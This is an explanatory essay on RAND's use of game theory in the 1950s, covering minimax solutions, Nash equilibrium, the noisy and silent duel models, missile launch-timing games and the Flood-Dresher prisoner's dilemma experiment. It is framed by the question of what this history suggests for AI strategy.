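# RAND's investment in game theory in the 1950s, its limited use for strategy, and what that suggests for AI strategy

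## What is game theory, and why did RAND invest in it?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the choices of all parties. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set it out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), a difficult book of more than 600 pages. The RAND Corporation was a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that worked largely for the US Air Force. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, calls it "unquestionably the leading center" for game theory during most of the two decades after the book appeared.

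RAND's founders and mathematicians wanted a science of war. They got lasting mathematics and some useful analysis of tactics from game theory, but almost no nuclear strategy. By about 1960, RAND's own analysts were saying so. The episode matters again because researchers now apply game theory and formal decision theory (the mathematical study of what a rational agent should choose, given its beliefs and values) to how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence.

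### A zero-sum game, solved

In game theory, a game is a model made up of players, strategies and payoffs. A player can be one person or a group, such as an army, whose members all want the same result. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation that could come up. A payoff, or utility, is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome.

Take a bomber that can reach its target by a northern or a southern route. The defender has one fighter squadron and can cover only one of them, and each side must choose before it learns what the other has chosen. The northern route is short, and the bomber always gets through if no fighters are there. The southern route is longer and passes over some guns, but it has cloud to hide in. Suppose these are the bomber's chances of getting through, in per cent:

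| | Defender covers north | Defender covers south |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber flies north | 20 | 100 |
| Bomber flies south | 80 | 40 |

The bomber's commander wants a high number and the defender wants a low one. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. One table is enough for both players because the defender's payoffs are the negatives of the commander's.

Suppose each side picks one route and sticks to it. The bomber's worst result is 20 if it flies north and 40 if it flies south, so a cautious commander flies south and is sure of at least 40. The defender, reasoning the same way, covers north and is sure of conceding no more than 80. Because these two guarantees differ, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the bomber always flew south, the defender would move the squadron south, the bomber would switch to the north, the squadron would follow, and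 the cycle would repeat.

The way out is a mixed strategy, a choice among actions made at random with fixed probabilities. Let the bomber fly north with probability *p*. If the defender covers north, the bomber's chance is 20*p* + 80(1 − *p*), or 80 − 60*p*. If the defender covers south, it is 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*), or 40 + 60*p*. One figure falls as *p* rises and the other climbs, so the worst case is least bad where they are equal, at *p* = 1/3, and there both come to 60. The same sum for the defender gives a coin toss between the two routes, which holds the bomber to 60 whatever the bomber does. The two guarantees, 40 and 80 before, now meet. (The bomber uses the fast route only one time in three because that is the route where the result swings most with the defender's choice.)

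A strategy that guarantees the best worst case is a minimax strategy. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the guarantees meet in every two-person zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. Write *x* for a mixed strategy of the first player, *y* for one of the second, and *E*(*x*, *y*) for the first player's average payoff. By the minimax theorem,

max over *x* of [ min over *y* of *E*(*x*, *y*) ] = min over *y* of [ max over *x* of *E*(*x*, *y*) ] = *v*.

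The left side is the most the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest limit the second player can put on the first player's payoff. Both sides equal *v*, the value of the game, which is 60 here. In games such as chess, where both players see every earlier move, the two sides are equal even if neither player randomises.

The bomber's commander could announce the one-in-three rule publicly, and the defender could not exploit it as long as the draw for tonight's flight stayed secret. If the commander tossed a fair coin instead, a defender who found out would cover north every time and cut the bomber's chance from 60 to 50 percent. But in *Game Theory*, a draft chapter circulated for comment, the RAND analysts Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann (1957) pointed out that a player who leaves no opening for a clever enemy also gives up some of the chance to profit from a stupid one. In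 the bomber game, the player gives up all of it, because under the one-in-three rule the bomber's chance is 60 percent whatever the defender does.

### Nash equilibrium

Few real conflicts are zero-sum. Both sides can lose a war, and both can gain from avoiding one. In 1950 John Nash, then a graduate student at Princeton, defined a solution that covers such cases too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, if players may randomise. In a two-person zero-sum game the equilibrium strategies are the minimax strategies, so the bomber's one-in-three rule and the defender's coin toss form a Nash equilibrium.

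Equilibrium can be a less useful guide outside zero-sum games, because a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. For example, two allied squadrons that are out of radio contact might have to meet at either an eastern or a western airfield. Meeting in the east is worth 2 to the first squadron and 1 to the second, meeting in the west is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. Both going east is an equilibrium, and so is both going west, and nothing in the definition of equilibrium favours one over the other. In a third equilibrium, each squadron goes to its preferred airfield with probability 2/3. Each then gets 2/3 on average, which is less than the 1 it would get from meeting at the airfield it likes less.

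The safest strategy is different again. A squadron that goes to its favourite field one time in three is sure of an average payoff of 2/3, whatever its ally does. But if the second squadron plays safe, the first does better by flying east every time, so the two safe strategies are not an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, which two RAND mathematicians devised in 1950, the only equilibrium leaves both players worse off than they could have been.

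With three or more players, coalitions can form, and much of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book is about them. Kahn and Mann described a game in which any two of Tom, Dick and Harry can combine each evening to make the third pay them a dollar the next day. Tom and Dick start by sharing Harry's dollar. Harry then wins Tom over by offering him 90 cents of Dick's dollar, and Dick, furious, offers Harry both his own dollar and a share in robbing Tom. Theorists can describe the set of divisions that look stable (two players with 50 cents each, the third down a dollar), but they cannot tell Tom whom to trust. Nash turned the bargaining itself into moves in a larger game without coalitions. According to Weintraub (2016), in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, this made the result less interesting to military planners, who wanted to know how real players would decide.

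### How the theory reached RAND

RAND grew out of a worry that scientists would leave military work after the Second World War. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces during the war, thought scientists had done much to win it and expected them to return to universities and industry. In the autumn of 1945, according to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, Arnold had 30 million dollars left in the wartime research budget and pledged 10 million of it to a new civilian group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. The group was called RAND, short for "research and development". Its position was awkward because it advised the Air Force on what to buy while Douglas sold the Air Force aircraft. In May 1948, RAND became an independent non-profit corporation.

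Game theory reached RAND through the idea of "military worth". During World War II, the mathematician Warren Weaver directed the Applied Mathematics Panel, a government body that put mathematicians to work on military problems. Weaver wanted a single index for the gains and losses of an operation, so that planners could compare unlike things. Weintraub recounts that in a 1945 study of air warfare, Weaver compared this index to economists' concept of utility and urged readers to look up the numerical theory of utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

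Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few rules of consistency, one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. This result allows a theorist to average payoffs, as in the bomber game, but someone still has to supply the numbers. Weaver's index was supposed to do that for war, but his panel never turned it into a working set of tools.

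Three of the panel's staff, John Williams, Olaf Helmer and Edwin Paxson, took the project with them to RAND, which set up an Evaluation of Military Worth Section. According to Hounshell, the section argued over its programme at a meeting in December 1946. The Princeton statistician Samuel Wilks wanted to stay close to hard data on how many weapons there were, what they did to targets and how well countermeasures worked, because he thought every step away from such data made the results less reliable. Helmer wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty, and the group ended up closer to his view. The section later split into departments of mathematics, economics and social science.

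Williams, an astronomer by training, ran the mathematics side and pushed its members towards game theory that might be useful in air warfare. He greatly admired von Neumann and in December 1947 persuaded him to become a part-time consultant. Morgenstern also consulted. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, a history from the professional society for operations research, lists Lloyd Shapley, Melvin Dresher, J.C.C. McKinsey, Martin Shubik, Rufus Isaacs and Richard Bellman among the early contributors to game theory at RAND. Nash worked there too, and the statistician David Blackwell of Howard University was a consultant. These researchers studied duels, which are games about when to fire, and pursuit games, in which a fighter chases a bomber or one submarine hunts another.

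The Air Force and the Navy both paid for this talent. The Office of Naval Research, where the mathematician Mina Rees had designed the grant programme, supported a group at Princeton under Albert Tucker. Tucker's seminar trained much of the first generation of game theorists, including Shapley, Shubik and Nash, so the Navy was in effect helping to train RAND's researchers.

RAND spent a modest share of its budget on game theory, but the people working on it were extraordinarily able. By Hounshell's figures, mathematics received 12 per cent of the research budget in the first half of 1949, compared with 29 per cent for missiles and 6 per cent for economics. Game theory must have received less than the full 12 per cent, since the mathematicians also worked on computing and planning methods.

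In the summer of 1948, the young economist Kenneth Arrow was at RAND, thinking about how to apply game theory to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Helmer asked him in what sense a country has a utility function, since the theory needs a payoff for each player and the players here were countries. Arrow replied that economists had dealt with this, and agreed to write up an explanation. The write-up became *Social Choice and Individual Values*, whose central theorem is that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. The theorem made Arrow famous, but it did not resolve Helmer's concern about treating countries as players.

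### What military analysts saw in it

RAND hoped to build on the wartime success of operations research, the scientific study of military operations from data. In a well-known example described in American Heritage, British aircraft were dropping depth charges set to explode 100 feet down, assuming that a submerging U-boat had about two minutes' warning and would have reached that depth. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues found in the combat records that this was true on average, but that aircrews could no longer locate a boat that had gone so deep. They could hit only the boats they had surprised, which were at about 25 feet. Coastal Command changed the setting, and the results improved so much that captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive.

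The work was brilliant, but it took the behaviour of U-boat captains as given, and it helped that the captains misread what had happened to them. An analyst who plans against a future enemy has no such records, and must expect the enemy to study the plan and adjust. Game theory was built for that case. Writing at RAND, Dalkey recalled in *Games and Simulations* (1964) that it was the first model that seemed conceptually suited to conflict, where an opponent controls some of the variables.

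Dalkey also remembered how satisfying the minimax solution was from a military point of view. It was the best strategy available against an equally perceptive enemy, and a commander could announce it beforehand without expecting to lose by it. The enemy's mistakes could help the commander and never hurt, although in the bomber game they make no difference. The commander also didn't need secrecy or guesses about the enemy's intentions, which officers had always relied on.

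Game theory also resembled the "Estimate of the Situation" that American commanders already learned to write, in which they weighed each of their own courses of action against each thing the enemy was capable of doing. With the commander's options as rows and the enemy's as columns, the estimate becomes a payoff table. A commander who then picks the row with the best worst result is playing the cautious pure strategy that was worth 40 to the bomber. The theorists added the mixed strategy, which raised that value to 60.

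An obvious objection to that step was that there seems to be no reason to toss a coin over a battle that will happen only once. Kahn and Mann answered with the example of a war college instructor who teaches students how to fight a certain kind of engagement, knowing that the enemy will get hold of the lecture notes. Each student may fight only once, but if the notes prescribe a single action, the enemy can prepare for it every time, so the instructor has to teach a mixture. The argument works well for doctrine, which many people apply and the enemy can study. Kahn and Mann thought that somebody taking advice for a single decision should randomise as well, but admitted that this was harder to make convincing.

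Another reason was the kind of war that planners expected in the late 1940s, a single intense exchange of nuclear weapons between two enemies. Hounshell observes that this nearly perfectly matched the simplest game in the theory, a two-person zero-sum game played once.

### Great hopes and smaller ones

In a 1947 memorandum that Hounshell quotes, Williams wrote that the art of war was "at least in part, amenable to scientific handling", and that success with small parts of it during the war suggested scientists might treat the whole subject the same way. Game theory was one of several tools for this, along with systems analysis, RAND's method of comparing whole weapon systems by cost and effectiveness.

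Outside RAND the tone was less guarded. The journalist John McDonald introduced the theory to readers of the business magazine *Fortune* in 1948 and 1949, and expanded his articles into a short book, *Strategy in Poker, Business and War*, in 1950. Engelsberg Ideas' *John McDonald*, a profile by the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman, quotes him as writing that "War is chance, and minimax must be its modern philosophy." McDonald described minimax as one of the most talked-about novelties in learned circles, and presented the theory as a general account of strategy that would serve card players, executives and generals alike. He conceded that it was no help in "assessing values". This was a large concession, because a game can't be solved without payoffs, and payoffs depend on values.

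*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) had not claimed so much. In *The World the Game Theorists Made*, a history of the field, Erickson (2015) judged the book to be less a secure achievement than a promise of later ones, offering notations, metaphors and results that people in different fields could use as they liked.

By 1957 Kahn and Mann had a much more modest idea of what the theory was for. They wrote that most of the games mathematicians had studied were highly idealised, and that their numerical solutions were of little importance as advice or prediction. Some calculations were useful, but they thought the insights were far more valuable. A planner who worked through the examples would gain better judgment and a more exact vocabulary, but generally no precise rules for any realistic situation. They also counted it as a benefit that the reader would learn what mathematics could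 not yet do, "so that our ambitions will be curbed".

In one of their examples, a defender has two airfields, with two thirds of the aircraft on one and a third on the other, and two missiles that never miss. The enemy sends two planes, and any plane that gets through destroys the whole field. The optimal defence is to choose at random, putting both missiles on the large field with probability 4/7, one on each field with probability 2/7, and both on the small field with probability 1/7. On average, 5/7 of the aircraft survive.

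The last option stops the enemy from sending both planes against the small field every time. If the defender drops it and always guards the large field, the surviving share falls from 5/7 to 2/3, or about five percentage points. Kahn and Mann advised that a commander with any doubt about the assumptions, or about the security of the plans, might do best to guard the large field and ignore the mixture, even though the mixture was the correct solution to the model. This advice applies widely, because in war there is nearly always a chance that the model is wrong.

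They were even blunter about games that are not zero-sum, which they said might take economics, politics, psychology, salesmanship and history to treat properly. Their example was a friend named Alex, who bought unsold coats from two New York manufacturers every year. The coats were by then worthless to the sellers, so both sides would gain at a wide range of prices. Alex would insist that he had only dropped in to say hello. An insulting offer and a long tirade would follow, and after four or five hours the two sides would settle on a price of 10 to 12 dollars. One year, when Alex was in a hurry, someone advised him to skip the ritual and propose 12 dollars. He refused because a short haggle would end nearer 20 and set a bad precedent, and he bought no coats that year.

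The chapter closes with a series of "deterrence games", which Kahn and Mann analysed in words, without calculating solutions. In one, two enemies sit in a locked room above a keg of dynamite that either can set off. In the next version each has wired the other's house, and later each has a concrete cellar that may or may not survive the blast. Kahn and Mann considered who gains by announcing a threat first, who gains by striking first, and why nobody can use dynamite to stop a neighbour's boy from stealing apples.

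## What did the duel models solve?

Some of the most complete answers RAND got from game theory were about duels. In a duel, each side's accuracy rises as it waits to fire, but so does the risk that the other side will hit first. Mathematicians solved the simplest duels exactly, and RAND hoped such solutions would help a fighter pilot decide when to open fire on a bomber carrying an atomic bomb.

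*David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, a classroom activity sheet from 2003, quotes Blackwell's memory of a conversation at RAND in the late 1940s. Someone asked when you should shoot if you and another person are walking towards each other, each with one bullet. Anyone who misses has to keep walking, which Blackwell said gave the problem its drama. The group worked out the theory in about a day. Blackwell then thought of making the guns silent, which makes the solution quite different because a duelist who is still alive cannot tell whether the other has fired and missed or still has the bullet.

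In both versions, time runs from 0, when the duelists are too far apart to hit each other, to 1, when they can't miss. The first duelist's accuracy at time *t* is *p*(*t*) and the second's is *q*(*t*), and both rise steadily from 0 to 1. The game is zero-sum, and the first duelist's payoff is +1 if only the first duelist hits, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both hit at once or both miss.

### The noisy duel

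In the noisy duel, each side hears the other's shot. If one duelist fires and misses, the other can walk up to point-blank range and fire at time 1, when a hit is certain. Whoever fires first therefore loses the duel unless that shot hits.

If the first duelist fires first, at time *t*, the average payoff is *p*(*t*) − [1 − *p*(*t*)], or 2*p*(*t*) − 1. If the second duelist fires first, it is 1 − 2*q*(*t*). The first expression climbs with time and the second falls, and they meet where

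*p*(*t*) + *q*(*t*) = 1.

Both duelists should fire when their accuracies add up to 1. Ha (2019) explains why with an example in *Three Way Duels*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology. Suppose your accuracy has reached 1/2 and your opponent's is only 3/10. If you shoot now, you win half the time, but if your opponent shoots first, you win seven times in ten, so you would rather let your opponent fire. Once the accuracies reach 3/5 and 2/5, you win three times in five whoever shoots first. If you wait any longer, your opponent can fire just before you with a better than 2/5 chance of hitting.

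To check that this is a minimax strategy, suppose the first duelist plans to fire at that moment, *t*\*, unless the other has already fired and missed. An opponent who fires earlier is less accurate, which helps the first duelist. If the opponent waits, the first duelist's average payoff is 2*p*(*t*\*) − 1. If both fire together, it is *p*(*t*\*) − *q*(*t*\*), which also equals 2*p*(*t*\*) − 1 because the two accuracies sum to 1 at *t*\*. So the first duelist is sure of at least that much on average, and the same argument for the second duelist shows that neither can do better against good play.

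If both accuracies equal *t*, both duelists fire at *t* = 1/2 and the game is even. If the second duelist is short-sighted, with accuracy *t*², the condition becomes *t* + *t*² = 1. Both still fire at the same moment, now *t* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, even though the second is a much worse shot for most of the approach. The better shot wins about 62 per cent of the time, and the value of the game is √5 − 2, or about 0.24.

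### The silent duel

When the guns are silent, a duelist who has survived a shot does not know it, and so cannot safely walk up to point-blank range. Each has to settle on a firing time in advance. Let both accuracies equal *t*, and suppose you fire at *x* and your opponent at *y*. If you are first, you hit with probability *x*, and if you miss, your opponent hits with probability *y*. Your average payoff is

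*x* − (1 − *x*)*y* = *x* − *y* + *xy*.

If your opponent is first, it is

−*y* + (1 − *y*)*x* = *x* − *y* − *xy*.

No fixed firing time is safe. An opponent who knows you will fire at *x* can fire an instant earlier, which makes your average payoff about −*x*². If you fire at 1/2, the right time in the noisy duel, you lose 1/4 on average. Firing very early doesn't help, because your opponent can then wait until time 1, which makes your average payoff 2*x* − 1. The best fixed time is *x* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, where the two payoffs are equal, but you can still lose about 0.17 on average. Since the two duelists are identical, each should be able to break even on average, but they have to randomise their firing times to do so.

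It was not obvious that randomising would work, because von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games with a finite number of strategies, and a duelist can fire at any of infinitely many moments. Some games with infinitely many strategies have no value. Ha works through one, due to Sion and Wolfe, in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. Even with mixed strategies, the first player can guarantee only 1/3, while the second can hold the first only to 3/7. Duels avoid this problem because the payoff jumps only where the two firing times coincide. RAND's mathematicians worked on the general problem as well as on particular duels. RAND's *M. A. Girshick*, a list of the statistician's work there, includes a 1948 report on zero-sum games with either a finite number or a continuum of strategies.

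Suppose, then, that you fire at a random time between some starting point *a* and 1, with probability density *f*. The area under *f* between two times is the probability that you fire between them. Your opponent is identical to you, so they should use the same density. They would only randomize over times that do equally well for them, so your average payoff must be the same for every time *y* between *a* and 1 at which they might fire. Since the game is even, that payoff must be 0.

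Let *m* be the average accuracy of your shot, and let *G*(*y*) be the part of *m* that comes from shots fired before *y*. Averaging the two payoff formulas over your firing times gives

*m* − *y* + *yG*(*y*) − *y*[*m* − *G*(*y*)] = 0,

which rearranges to

*G*(*y*) = (1 + *m*)/2 − *m*/(2*y*).

The rest follows from what *G* means:

- By time 1 you have fired all your shots, so *G*(1) = *m*. The formula gives *G*(1) = 1/2, so *m* = 1/2.
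- Before *a* you have fired none, so *G*(*a*) = 0. With *m* = 1/2 this becomes 3/4 − 1/(4*a*) = 0, so *a* = 1/3.
- *G* grows at the rate *y* *f*(*y*), and the formula grows at the rate 1/(4*y*²), so *f*(*y*) = 1/(4*y*³).

The optimal strategy is therefore to fire at random with density 1/(4*t*³) between 1/3 and 1. The area under a density must be 1, and here it is:

∫ from 1/3 to 1 of 1/(4*t*³) d*t* = [−1/(8*t*²)] from 1/3 to 1 = −1/8 + 9/8 = 1.

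A duelist who fires before 1/3 is certain to be first, but the shot is too likely to miss to be worth taking. It hits with probability *t*. If it misses, with probability 1 − *t*, the opponent later fires a shot that hits half the time on average. The early shot is therefore worth *t* − (1 − *t*)/2, or (3*t* − 1)/2, which is negative until *t* reaches 1/3.

The density is highest at 1/3 and drops quickly after that. Half of all shots come before 0.45, and about one in ten comes after 0.75. To use the strategy, a duelist could draw a number *u* uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and fire at time 1/√(9 − 8*u*).

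Ha also asks what happens if the duel starts late, as when two aircraft come out of cloud close together. Starting before accuracy reaches 1/3 makes no difference, since neither duelist would have fired by then. If they meet when their accuracy is 0.4, each should fire at once with probability 5/8, and otherwise wait until 0.5 and then use the same density as before. If they meet at 0.5 or later, both should fire immediately. The RAND report *On Games of Timing* proved that solutions of this shape are typical. In the symmetric game it analysed, the optimal strategy is unique, and it is either a density from some point up to 1 or such a density combined with some chance of acting at the start.

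### Fighters against bombers

RAND's researchers wrote up many variations of the duel. Girshick extended the silent duel to arbitrary accuracies. Bellman and Blackwell's *A Bomber-Fighter Duel* (1949) studied a fighter that can fire a single burst of rockets at a bomber, which defends itself by firing intermittently. Quade's *The Duel with Time of Flight Not Zero* (1949) dropped the assumption that shots arrive instantly. Shapley's *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing* (1949) proved that in certain duels neither side needs a mixed strategy if the rate of fire can vary continuously. This may be because a gunner with plenty of ammunition can spread real bullets over time, while the silent duelist has only one bullet and has to spread the probability of firing it.

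O'Neill (1990) writes in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* that defence against atomic bombers was the pressing problem of the time, and that the duel models addressed when an interceptor should open fire on a bomber and when the bomber should fire back. The payoff was the probability of destroying the bomber and did not depend on whether the interceptor survived.

Callous as it sounds, the defenders would gladly trade a fighter for an atomic bomber, because one bomber could destroy a city. This made the zero-sum assumption easy to defend. The attackers wanted the bomber to get through just as much as the defenders wanted it stopped, and the two sides had nothing to bargain over in the air. O'Neill adds that the weapon's destructiveness justified treating the encounter as a game played once. With a city at stake, neither side had much reason to sacrifice this encounter for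 an advantage in the next.

The noisy duel has the same solution under this payoff. If the fighter fires first, it destroys the bomber with probability *p*(*t*). If the bomber fires first, it misses with probability 1 − *q*(*t*), and the fighter then closes in and destroys it. These probabilities are equal when the accuracies sum to 1, as before. The solution to the silent duel does change, because if both sides miss, the bomber flies on to its target, which counts as a defeat for the fighter instead of a draw.

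Solutions like these could also help in choosing weapons. Caywood and Thomas (1955), of the University of Chicago's Institute for Air Weapons Research, pointed out in *Applications of Game Theory in Fighter Versus Bomber Combat* that analysts generally judged a proposed weapon by its computed performance in a typical combat. The computation had to assume certain tactics, which either side could easily change. In the noisy duel, suppose jamming cuts the accuracy of the bomber's guns from *t* to *t*². The fighter's chance of success rises from 50 to 62 per cent, but only if the pilot waits until 0.618 to fire. A pilot who still fired at 1/2 would succeed only half the time, so an analyst who held tactics fixed would conclude that the jamming was worthless.

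Little of this work seems to have reached pilots. In an oral history recorded by the University of California, Berkeley, in 2002, Blackwell said he was not aware of any applications of his duel work. He said he would look at a real problem to see whether it suggested interesting mathematics, and usually distorted the situation so much that the results no longer helped with it. He may have missed some uses, because he was only a visitor at RAND and, as O'Neill observes, secrecy often kept even theorists with security clearance from learning what their colleagues had done. But he was well placed to judge how far the mathematics was from an air battle.

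### Launching missiles under attack

Between 1957 and 1961, RAND's mathematicians returned to timing problems, this time for intercontinental missiles. According to O'Neill, crews had to raise the first of these missiles out of vertical silos or horizontal "coffins" and prepare them for launch, and during that time the missiles were easier to destroy. In papers by Melvin Dresher and Selmer Johnson, a missile base chooses a series of launch times while an attacker chooses when its warheads will arrive. Each warhead has one probability of destroying a missile still in its silo and a higher probability of destroying one outside. The payoff is the number of missiles the base manages to launch.

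A cut-down example shows the dilemma. A base has one missile and can launch it in the first hour or the second, and the attacker has one warhead to land in either hour. Suppose the warhead destroys the missile 90 per cent of the time if it arrives during the launch, and 30 per cent of the time if the missile is still in its silo. A warhead that arrives after the launch hits an empty site. These are the missile's chances of getting away, in per cent:

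| | Warhead lands in hour 1 | Warhead lands in hour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in hour 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Launch in hour 2 | 70 | 10 |

A base with a predictable schedule can count on only 10 per cent. If it launches in the first hour with probability 0.4, it gets 46 per cent whatever the attacker does.

If the missile instead fires from inside its silo, and the warhead destroys it only 30 per cent of the time even during the launch, both entries of 10 become 70. Launching in the first hour is then at least as good as waiting against either attack, so the base no longer needs to randomise. O'Neill reports that by 1962 the United States had begun to deploy missiles that fired directly from their silos, and this engineering change made the timing problem less relevant.

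The solutions were sound. When Dalkey defended military game theory in 1964, he could point to missile-timing duels among the solved games, and he thought zero-sum analysis looked appropriate for such tactical interactions.

### What a duel solution needs

To solve a duel, an analyst has to know both sides' accuracy curves, and a mistake about the enemy's can give the enemy the advantage. Suppose the first duelist in a noisy duel believes the opponent's accuracy is *t*² when it is really *t*. The first duelist plans to wait until *t* = 0.618 and expects to win 62 per cent of the time. An opponent who knows about the mistake can fire just before then and win 62 per cent of the time instead. The enemy therefore has a reason to encourage such mistakes. *Optimal Altitude for Antimissile Detonations* (Kitchen 1962) analyses a game in which an attacker chooses the height at which a missile's warhead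 explodes and the defender chooses the height for an interceptor's. The solution depends on how much damage the warhead does at each height and how likely the interceptor is to kill it. According to the RAND summary, each side would normally conceal such information from the other.

Later theorists allowed for some ignorance among the duelists, but their models needed additional data. In *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty*, one duelist sees the other from the start but does not know when it has been seen. The solution still requires both accuracy curves, as well as the probability of detection at every distance. Teraoka (1979), in *A Single-Bullet Duel with Uncertain Information Available to the Duelists*, solved a duel in which it is uncertain whether the guns are silent or noisy.

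The analyst also needs a single clear objective. In the original duel, the payoff is 0 whether the duelists kill each other or both walk away unhurt, but a duelist who wants to live would not value these outcomes equally. The interceptor model avoids this problem by counting only whether the bomber survives, not whether the fighter does. If each side cares about its own survival as well as the other's destruction, the game is no longer zero-sum and the minimax argument no longer gives a solution. *Games of Timing* (Garnaev 2000) treats a non-zero-sum version of the silent duel.

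Finally, the list of possible moves has to be complete. Blackwell's duelists must keep walking forward, whereas a real bomber can turn back or fly with an escort. The times at which the duelists can fire also matter. In the activity sheet's version of the silent duel, they can fire only after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds, and their accuracy rises by a sixth each second. Firing at 3 seconds, with accuracy 1/2, is then perfectly safe, and nobody needs to randomise. In continuous time, an opponent can beat that plan by firing when accuracy is between 1/3 and 1/2, but the activity sheet allows no shot in that interval. If the duelists could also fire on the half-second, an opponent who shot at 2.5 seconds would have the advantage.

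## What did RAND's prisoner's dilemma experiments show?

Two rival powers that are both paying for an arms race can gain by cooperating, unlike a fighter and a bomber in combat. Nash equilibrium gave theorists a way to analyze such conflicts. In January 1950, when the idea was brand new, RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested it by having two colleagues play a small game 100 times for pennies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they wanted to know whether players who could not make binding agreements would learn to reach the equilibrium. The test was hard because, as Roth (1993) points out in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, the equilibrium of their game pays both players much less than cooperation does.

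The players were Armen Alchian, an economist at UCLA and RAND, and John Williams, who ran mathematics at RAND. They could communicate only through their choices.

### The game and the prediction

These are the payoffs for one round in cents, with Alchian's first:

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

If they play only once, Alchian does better by defecting whatever Williams does. He gets 1 cent rather than ½ if Williams cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if Williams defects. Williams also does better by defecting, getting 2 cents rather than 1 if Alchian cooperates, and ½ rather than −1 if Alchian defects. Both therefore defect, although each would get half a cent more if both cooperated. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The game also favors Williams, who earns more than Alchian whenever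 they make the same choice.

Over 100 rounds, always defecting is no longer the best strategy against every partner. Against a partner who cooperates until crossed and then defects for good, Alchian would earn 50 cents by always cooperating and only one cent by always defecting. But the equilibrium prediction does not change, because of an argument called backward induction. Both players defect in round 100 because no rounds follow it. Since they know this in advance, nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Perfectly rational players, each sure of the other's rationality, would therefore defect 100 times. Alchian would earn nothing and Williams 50 cents, when cooperating throughout would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar.

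### What Alchian and Williams did

Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65, by Roth's account. Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a teaching page, reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Only one set of rounds fits all four numbers:

| | Williams cooperated | Williams defected |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperated | 60 rounds | 8 rounds |
| Alchian defected | 18 rounds | 14 rounds |

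Backward induction implies that both players would defect in all 100 rounds, but they both defected in only 14. Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams earned 65. Their total of $1.05 was roughly halfway between the 50 cents they would have made by always defecting and the $1.50 they would have made by always cooperating.

Both players wrote comments during the game that help explain their choices. Alchian began by expecting both of them to defect, while Williams saw early on that cooperation would pay. After about ten rounds both were mostly cooperating, but Alchian still defected from time to time, and Williams would defect in the next round to punish him. In *Fairness vs. Goodness*, Yudkowsky (2009) interprets Alchian's defections as attempts to even up the totals. Alchian complained, "He won't share," while Williams wrote, "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way." Williams also called Alchian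 a stinker, a knave and a shady character.

Alchian had a point, since a full run of cooperation would have given Williams twice as much as Alchian. But the players couldn't transfer money, so Alchian could only close the gap by defecting while Williams cooperated. This was a wasteful way to share, because each such defection gained Alchian half a cent and lost Williams two. If Williams had tolerated one in every five rounds, both would have ended with 60 cents. A bribe would have been far cheaper, as Yudkowsky suggests. After 100 rounds of cooperation, 25 cents from Williams would have left each of them with 75.

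Williams's view was also defensible, because mutual cooperation earned each player half a cent more than mutual defection. The two players had different ideas of an equal split, and they could express their disagreement only by defecting.

Both players cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

### Nash's objection

Flood and Dresher showed their draft to Nash and printed his reply. Nash thought the experiment was flawed as a test of equilibrium because it was really "one large multimove game". A strategy in that game is a complete plan, including how to react to whatever the other player has done. In zero-sum games, one can treat a series of rounds as separate games because the players have no joint gains to protect with threats of retaliation. The rounds in this experiment interacted far too much to be treated separately. Nash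 suggested rotating the partners and not telling players what the others had chosen until all the trials were over.

Nash was right that the experiment did not test the one-round equilibrium, but the equilibrium prediction also failed for the large game. Nash's own comment says that the only exact equilibrium of that game has both players defecting throughout, and Alchian and Williams did not come close to that. Flood and Dresher replied that they would not change their interpretation. They took the result as evidence that people do not generally play equilibrium strategies, and they were right about at least this pair.

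Nash's explanation of the cooperation is the more valuable part of the comment. If each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good, their strategies are very nearly an equilibrium over 100 rounds. The most Alchian can gain by departing from his is half a cent on top of 50 cents, by defecting in the last round. Williams can gain at most one cent on top of a dollar.

If nobody knows which round will be the last, the same pair of strategies can be an exact equilibrium. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. For Alchian, cooperation is worth ½/(1 − δ) on average, while a defection brings 1 now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when

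½/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2.

A defection brings Williams 2 now and ½ in every later round, so the condition is

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + ½δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/3.

So neither player has a reason to defect first as long as the chance of another round is at least two in three.

Nash thought that 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason all the way back from the last one, so people would play roughly as if they didn't know when the game would end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". That phrase describes the last 18 rounds well. Nash was surprised at how much money the players had wasted, and wrote that "one would have thought them more rational."

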